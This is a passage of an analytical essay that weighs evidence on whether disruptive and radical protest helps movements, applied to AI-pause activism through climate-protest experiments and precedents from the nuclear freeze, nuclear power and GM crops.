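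Researchers disagree partly because they count different things as support for the cause, such as concern about climate change or support for a particular policy. The political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt tested how readers responded to news reports of a Danish motorway blockade and an interrupted British snooker match. Readers became 10 to 19% more likely to name climate change as a major problem, and their general concern did not change, but they liked the protesters' specific demands less. Danes who read about a blockade against new motorways became more favourable to building them, according to the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025).

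A larger trial, reported in Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, had more encouraging preliminary results. 2,573 people each read one of 100 real British news articles about disruptive environmental protests, and 649 others read none. Readers were 13% more likely to name the environment as a top national problem, from a baseline of 13%. Their support for three environmental policies was 3% higher, from a baseline of 47%, but the share who saw themselves as environmentalists was 5% lower, from a baseline of 54%.

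The use of real articles is a strength, because most of the other experiments used invented stories. But the comparison group read nothing, and any article about the environment would probably bring the subject to mind, so disruption probably doesn't explain all of the rise in salience. A comparison with articles about peaceful marches would be fairer, although Vandeweerdt notes that such marches have trouble getting any coverage.

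People are also poor judges of their own reactions. In a survey described in the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents said that disruptive protests reduced their support for action on climate change, and 13% said they increased it. But reminding some respondents of the protests did not change their beliefs about climate change. Polls in which people say that a blockade reduced their support are therefore weak evidence of a backlash.

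### Three years of Just Stop Oil

Studies in which people read a single article can't measure the effects of years of disruption. Berglund and colleagues studied Just Stop Oil's whole campaign, from 2022 to 2025, and asked separately whether it had harmed public support for climate policy, public support for climate activism, government policy, and the right to protest.

Just Stop Oil became well known, but few people knew what it wanted. In a July 2023 survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could roughly state its demand, an end to new oil and gas projects. Many of the others may have taken its name literally. Newspapers quoted its activists about half as often in June 2023 as in April 2022, and increasingly quoted annoyed members of the public.

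Press coverage of oil and gas licences grew from 106 articles in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge of stories about Just Stop Oil. The government was also arguing for new licences that summer, so the protests can't be credited with all of the increase. Public opinion turned against a ban on new licences during 2023 but had returned to about its earlier level by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues attribute the temporary shift mainly to the government's case for energy security, since few people knew that Just Stop Oil wanted a ban. Concern about climate change stayed high throughout.

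Just Stop Oil's activists themselves faced serious consequences. Only 16% of the public viewed the group favourably, and in July 2024 a court sentenced five members to between four and five years in prison. In polling, 29% of people favoured prison sentences for disruptive protest in general, but a majority approved of the harsh sentences given to the group's members.

Even a real backlash may not last. Ostarek, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied an animal rights protest at the Grand National, a British horse race. People who knew about the protest had more negative attitudes towards animals immediately afterwards, but the difference was gone six months later. Benefits may fade just as quickly, but most of the experiments couldn't detect this because they measured opinion only once, minutes after people had read something.

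### Hunger strikes, threats and an attack

AI activists' most extreme peaceful tactic so far is the hunger strike. In September 2025, activists fasted outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. A hunger strike harms only the person fasting and blocks nobody, so the research on blockades is a poor guide to it. Joly and colleagues mention a closer parallel, an experiment in which people thought better of rebel groups after reading that they used demonstrations or hunger strikes. Reading about blockades or sit-ins made no clear difference. Rebels fighting a government are very different from AI activists, but the result gives no reason to expect a backlash.

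In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a person who had been associated with Stop AI. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but nobody was hurt (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested*, 2026). Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

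PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). PauseAI acknowledged in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. The head of the Future of Life Institute said that violence had "no place in the conversation about the future of AI", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Altman published a family photograph, hoping it would deter another attacker.

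The radical flank experiments don't fit this case well because they describe organised groups with stated aims, while the suspect seems to have belonged to no group. Studies of real violence are more relevant, and they mostly suggest that it hurts the movements concerned. Dasch and colleagues cite research finding that Green parties won fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage, and that a riot during anti-austerity protests in Barcelona reduced support for the movement. Wasow similarly found that violent protests in 1968 reduced the Democratic vote.

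The condemnations were both decent and tactically sensible, because Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to benefit more when they publicly separate themselves from radicals. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), PauseAI also argued that worried people with no peaceful outlet are more likely to act alone. That is plausible, but one case can't test it. The suspect had access to a peaceful group's forum for two years, and nobody knows how many other members such a group has calmed down. Nor can one case establish that talk of human extinction inspires violence, as a critic might argue.

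Polls taken later in the year don't show whether the attack changed public opinion. The AP-NORC poll in October shows only that worry about AI was still widespread, not what people thought of the groups that protest against it. To measure the attack's effect, pollsters would have needed to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after it. If the reaction faded as it did after the Grand National, a poll six months later would not detect it.

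### Whether the public can tell AI groups apart

Social Change Lab warned that a positive radical flank effect may work best in a large movement, such as the climate movement, where people can easily tell radicals from moderates. The Lab studied only one movement, so this was a suggestion rather than a finding. But it makes sense, because people can't contrast two groups if they have heard of only one or think they are the same.

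AI safety groups look badly placed by this standard. Before the M25 protests, 87% of the people surveyed said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and the questionnaire told them what Friends of the Earth did. PauseAI and Stop AI are far smaller and, as Goldman noted after the attack, have similar names. A reader who first heard of both groups in a story about a firebombing would have little reason to think of PauseAI as the moderate one. For now, PauseAI probably risks losing more from being associated with Stop AI than it could gain from looking moderate beside it.

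The experiments also cast doubt on the popular argument that demanding a complete halt makes ordinary regulation look modest. Simpson and colleagues varied a group's demands separately from its tactics. In the climate experiment, the radical version of the group wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, rather than phase out their use in cars and heating over 15 years. Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group, but the radical demand did not. The experiment measured support for groups rather than for laws, so a bold demand might still help in negotiations with a government.

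A group can also lose support by making bold demands. In the animal rights experiment, calling for a complete end to eating animals reduced support for a group about twice as much as violent and disruptive tactics did. If the public finds a halt to AI training equally extreme, PauseAI will lose much of the support that radical groups lose, even though its members obey the law.

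## Four precedents and whether they carry over to AI

Other movements have made demands similar to PauseAI's call for a halt. Campaigners have asked governments to freeze nuclear arsenals, close nuclear power stations and keep genetically modified (GM) crops out of fields, and some got much of what they wanted. In 2023 Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had joined several AI protests, collected such cases in response to AI executive Mustafa Suleyman's argument that societies have almost never held back a general-purpose technology for long.

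Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, argued that electricity and the printing press are poor comparisons for AI because individual tinkerers developed them. A few very rich companies build frontier AI, and the United States and China are competing over it. Harrison therefore looked for technologies that had similar commercial and strategic forces behind them and opponents with similar fears, and considered only cases where protest might have made a difference. For each outcome, Harrison guessed how much protest raised its probability.

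| Outcome | Percentage points credited to protest |
|---|---|
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| The nuclear treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Europe's halt to GM crop approvals | 30–50 |
| Specific UK emissions cuts after 2019 | 40–70 |

Harrison spent only two to five hours on each case, and the study is less reliable as a result. It states that Italy never introduced nuclear power, but Italy ran four reactors and closed the last in 1990, after a referendum. Harrison's other 2023 study, on GM crops alone, is more thorough. It took 70 to 80 hours and included a survey of six historians.

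### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed a freeze in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 a rally for the freeze in New York drew about 750,000 people according to *Calling to Halt*, and nearly a million according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Voters in nine of the ten states that held a referendum that autumn backed a freeze. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% supported it and 20% opposed it.

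Support for the freeze was more widespread than intense. Turnout on the freeze measures averaged 37.6%, slightly below the 40.2% for all referendums that year (Ranney 1983).

The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. But the resolution left negotiators to decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*), and President Reagan still refused to support it. In October the Senate set aside a freeze amendment by 58 votes to 40 (Voteview, *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*). Reagan won re-election the next year, and the United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze.

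Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, argues that the campaign changed policy all the same. Reagan had opposed every earlier nuclear arms agreement. In the autumn of 1983, with protests spreading in America and Europe, he told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons when he dealt with the Soviet leader. The two countries signed nuclear arms treaties in 1987 and 1991.

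By Wittner's dates, Reagan told the protesters "I'm with you" in April 1982 and accused them of being dupes of the Soviets that October and November. Harrison reverses the order and describes a conversion from hostility to support. The friendly words may have been partly tactical. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, cites a White House memo from the day before Reagan said them, in which an aide advised against deriding supporters of the freeze. Another aide argued that the administration had to adopt the language of the freeze to win over any significant part of the movement.

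The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who had joined the freeze protests as a student, gives the most careful assessment. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998) found statistical evidence that protest helped bring about American decisions to seek arms talks. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018), a later summary of this research, concluded that the freeze movement made the Reagan administration negotiate sooner than it had intended. Once talks were under way, protesters had little influence on what the treaties said.

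The treaties also needed a willing Soviet partner, and Reagan had none until Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Wittner replies that Gorbachev drew ideas from the Western peace movement, and Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, makes a similar case from the Soviet side. But his main examples are networks of scientists and physicians, which are stronger evidence for the value of expert contacts across borders than for that of mass rallies.

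*A future worth fighting for*, by Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, cites the ban on above-ground nuclear tests after the Cuban missile crisis as proof that rivals can step back from a dangerous technology. The ban is a better precedent than the freeze, because Knopf found that protests against fallout had pushed a test ban to the top of the American agenda. It was a partial success, since the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground.

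A pause on frontier AI would be harder to agree on than either. The freeze would have required two governments with roughly equal arsenals to stop where they were, and each could count most of the other's missiles by satellite. In AI, several companies are racing as well as states, the leaders would give up an advantage, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. Inspectors could count the large data centres and specialised chips used for training, which are the closest equivalent to missile silos. But a limit on computing power can go out of date. Leicht argues that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would now be making an unworkable demand.

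If Knopf is right, AI protests could help start negotiations but would have little control over the terms. This would seriously limit a movement whose aim depends on details such as which systems a treaty covers and who verifies compliance.

### Nuclear power and data centres

The results of campaigns against nuclear power varied widely by country. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared the campaigns in four countries in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). The French state gave opponents few ways to influence decisions and had the power to carry out its nuclear programme, so it kept building plants. In the United States and West Germany, opponents used courts and regulators to delay plants and make them more expensive, but could not win a clear change in national policy. In Sweden, political parties took up the issue, and the country held a referendum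 in 1980. The movements had similar complaints, so Kitschelt attributed much of the difference in results to political institutions.

American orders for new reactors had collapsed by the mid-1970s, as building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. That was before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which activists and critics alike often treat as the turning point. Protesters contributed to some of the delays, but the industry they opposed was already in trouble, and frontier AI companies are not.

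Germany's nuclear phase-out is the strongest case that protest works. The Green party grew out of the anti-nuclear movement and, in coalition with the Social Democrats, began a slow phase-out around 2000. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, a change worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies, according to Harrison. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Merkel faced mass protests and a threat from the Greens in state elections. She reversed course, and Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. France, by contrast, kept its reactors after Fukushima.

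In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, argues that oil companies spread fear of nuclear energy and that the resulting lack of nuclear power led to millions of premature deaths from air pollution. Ng fears that exaggerated worries about AI will likewise deprive people of its benefits.

Part of this claim is well founded. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's phase-out cost about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths caused by pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced nuclear power. Closing safe, working reactors can therefore kill people. But the estimate covers one country's decision to close existing plants, not the world's failure to build new ones, which was partly due to high costs. Ng gives no evidence that oil companies were the main source of the fear.

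Germany lost electricity that it already had and burned coal instead, whereas a pause on AI training would leave existing systems running and delay the benefits of better ones. Those benefits could be large, particularly in medicine. Whether they outweigh the danger depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and Ng's analogy rests on the assumption that the fear is overblown.

Local opposition to data centres is today's closest parallel to the old siting fights. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and another $46 billion delayed amid it by March 2025. Residents complain about electricity bills, water, noise and land, which fits the strong result for environmental harm in Social Change Lab's trial.

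Blocking sites probably doesn't slow frontier AI much. Most of the money in that count was for projects that opponents had delayed, not stopped. A company that loses one site can often build in another county or country, and many data centres do ordinary computing unrelated to training frontier models. Local fights might slow the field if they became common enough to make power and land scarce everywhere, or if they led to a national law.

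Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed such a law, a moratorium on new data centres. Leicht fears that this kind of pause would bind only the United States and leave out the measures that matter for safety. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* pointed out that the bill would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable protections. That answers part of the objection, but a country that makes its own chips could still continue developing AI.

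Activists also disagree about how to treat data-centre opponents whose claims are poorly supported. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* advises against responding to their concerns with corrections, because people hate being told what to think. An alliance that leaves those claims uncorrected may be larger, but it would support Ng's complaint that campaigners use whatever argument works.

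### Genetically modified crops

The European campaign against GM crops is the most encouraging precedent for anyone who wants to stop a technology before it causes a disaster. In the mid-1980s most Europeans had barely heard of the technology. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. GM crops had caused no large-scale harm, but mad cow disease had just destroyed trust in food regulators, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997 made genetic science seem unnatural.

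Campaigners used this mood to influence supermarkets and governments. Friends of the Earth and others put pressure on supermarkets, which could replace GM ingredients cheaply and feared losing customers. The British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large European retailers followed within about a year. Meanwhile several national governments, some with Green ministers, banned GM crops that the European Union had approved, and in June 1999 five of them refused to approve any more.

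The EU approved no new GM crops from about 1998 to 2004. Some farmers, mostly in Spain, continued to grow one type of insect-resistant maize, and Europe went on importing GM animal feed. American farmers kept planting GM crops, and by 2018 they grew them on more than 70 million hectares, compared with less than 0.1 million in Europe. The campaign therefore kept most GM farming out of Europe without stopping the technology's development.

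Europe's rules on GM crops have lasted but are loosening. Each crop still needs authorisation, and since 2015 member states have been able to ban farmers from growing approved crops. In December 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of these requirements.

Harrison gives protest 30 to 50 points of credit for the halt, and the sequence of events makes a large effect plausible. But the two methods that worked in Europe do not transfer easily to AI. AI has no middleman like the supermarket, which could drop GM food at little cost. Shoppers also gained almost nothing from GM food, whereas many people find AI useful and use it for free. A regional ban would also do less for safety. A European ban was enough for Europeans who did not want to eat GM food, but if an uncontrollable AI system is as dangerous as PauseAI fears, it would threaten Europeans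 wherever a company built it.

State laws in the United States are a closer parallel to national vetoes. Ng worries that a single state could hold back AI everywhere by passing a restrictive law, roughly as a few governments held back GM crops in Europe. Ng supports a White House proposal that would override state laws limiting AI development. If Congress adopts it, campaigners will lose their best chance of repeating the European strategy.

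Harrison thought in 2023 that the greatest weakness of AI protests was their lack of powerful allies, and concluded in the comments on *Efficacy of AI Activism* that the protests were more likely to raise awareness than to win a pause. The point about allies looks dated. Besides the moratorium bill, there is a June 2026 proposal from Anthropic, a leading AI company, for a way to monitor and enforce an optional pause, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. The article links the proposal to the danger of AI systems that improve their own code, and there is no evidence that protesters brought it about.

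These allies are still weaker than the ones GM campaigners had. Green ministers could block approvals, while Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would need a majority in Congress. A company that likes the option of a pause has not agreed to one. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (da Rui and Fournes, 2026), PauseAI's appeal for donations, reports that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told the group she agreed with it but needed more public support. PauseAI takes this as a reason to build a movement. It may be, but her reply could also have been a polite way to put off a decision.

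### Climate protest and the fear of capture

The writer Erik Hoel has made the most direct case for copying climate activists. Hoel wrote in 2023 that the right response to climate change in 1970 was to start campaigning rather than wait for a perfect plan or give up. Hoel summed up what works as "panic, lobbying, and outrage", in a passage that Transformer quotes.

Britain in 2019 seems to support this, though the protests there at most hastened a process that had already begun. The government asked its official climate advisers about a net-zero target in October 2018, before Extinction Rebellion's first large protests. The group blocked parts of central London in April 2019, and the House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May. In June, Britain became the first large economy to pass a law requiring net-zero emissions by 2050.

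Harrison's estimate for Britain, the highest in the table, should not add much confidence. It rests on the same three effects as Ozden's calculation of Extinction Rebellion's cost-effectiveness, so the two estimates are not independent.

The longer record is worse for Hoel's argument. According to Harrison, fossil fuels still supplied 84% of the world's energy about fifty years after 1970. Replacing them is a larger task than pausing the training of new AI models, because whole economies already ran on them. The movement may also have prevented something worse. But activists who expect dangerous AI within a few years cannot wait fifty years for results. In the United States, climate change also became a partisan issue, and de Simone and other AI campaigners hope to keep AI from becoming one.

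Leicht doubts that the precedents can carry over to AI. A safety movement would have to recruit people who care about jobs, inequality or the environment, and their simpler demands would gradually replace the original ones. Seat-belt campaigners could change their demands when road deaths stopped falling, but AI safety campaigners can't see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht also thinks that organised campaigning makes real public concern look manufactured. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, and Leicht believes that public opposition to the block influenced the vote because politicians saw it as spontaneous. Leicht would prefer small groups, such as young people or artists, to campaign on narrow causes.

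PauseAI shows signs of the drift that Leicht predicts. A director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the appeal, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Another commenter, who had been at the London march in February 2026, said that PauseAI's own speaker did not mention extinction. But the Australian director also said that volunteers steer conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction, so the group's public message can stay on extinction even if many members care more about other issues.

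Da Rui and Fournes accept that capture is a real danger and describe their defences: a single clear demand, a non-partisan message, and a licence that lets the central organisation take PauseAI's name away from a chapter that strays. These might protect the organisation, but they can't stop a politician from using public anger about AI for another purpose, which is Leicht's main worry.

The activists' better reply is that staying out would not prevent any of this. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* argues that an anti-AI movement is forming anyway and that people worried about extinction should try to steer it. Leicht, responding in the comments, agreed that the movement will come but said that safety advocates are likely to have enough influence to damage their own reputation and too little to shape the movement's demands. The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow and concerns how much influence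 a small group can have inside a large coalition. The climate movement offers no clear answer. AI's critics do not yet have a shared goal, whereas the climate movement's many factions hold together, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer, because they all want to slow and reverse warming.

### The campaigns people remember

Anyone who argues from precedents can find one that supports their view. When a critic of PauseAI suggested that environmentalism might have done more harm than good, Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK called such arguments "reference class tennis". He then countered with the abolitionists, the suffragettes and the civil rights movement.

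All of these movements are famous, and movements usually become famous by winning or by growing very large. Harrison adds to this selection bias by including only cases in which protest might have restrained a technology. Such cases can show that restraint is possible, which is enough to answer Suleyman, but not how often protest succeeds. Critics also choose cases selectively when they pick campaigns they think did harm, as Ng does with nuclear power.

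Comparisons that include failures are more informative. Kitschelt's four countries include France, where a large movement achieved little, and the GM campaign that succeeded in Europe achieved little in the United States. In both comparisons, protesters did better where they could reach a court, regulator, coalition partner or supermarket with the power to delay or refuse. AI protesters have found few such institutions so far, and most of the decisions they want to change are made in the United States and China, where members of PauseAI's European chapters can't vote.
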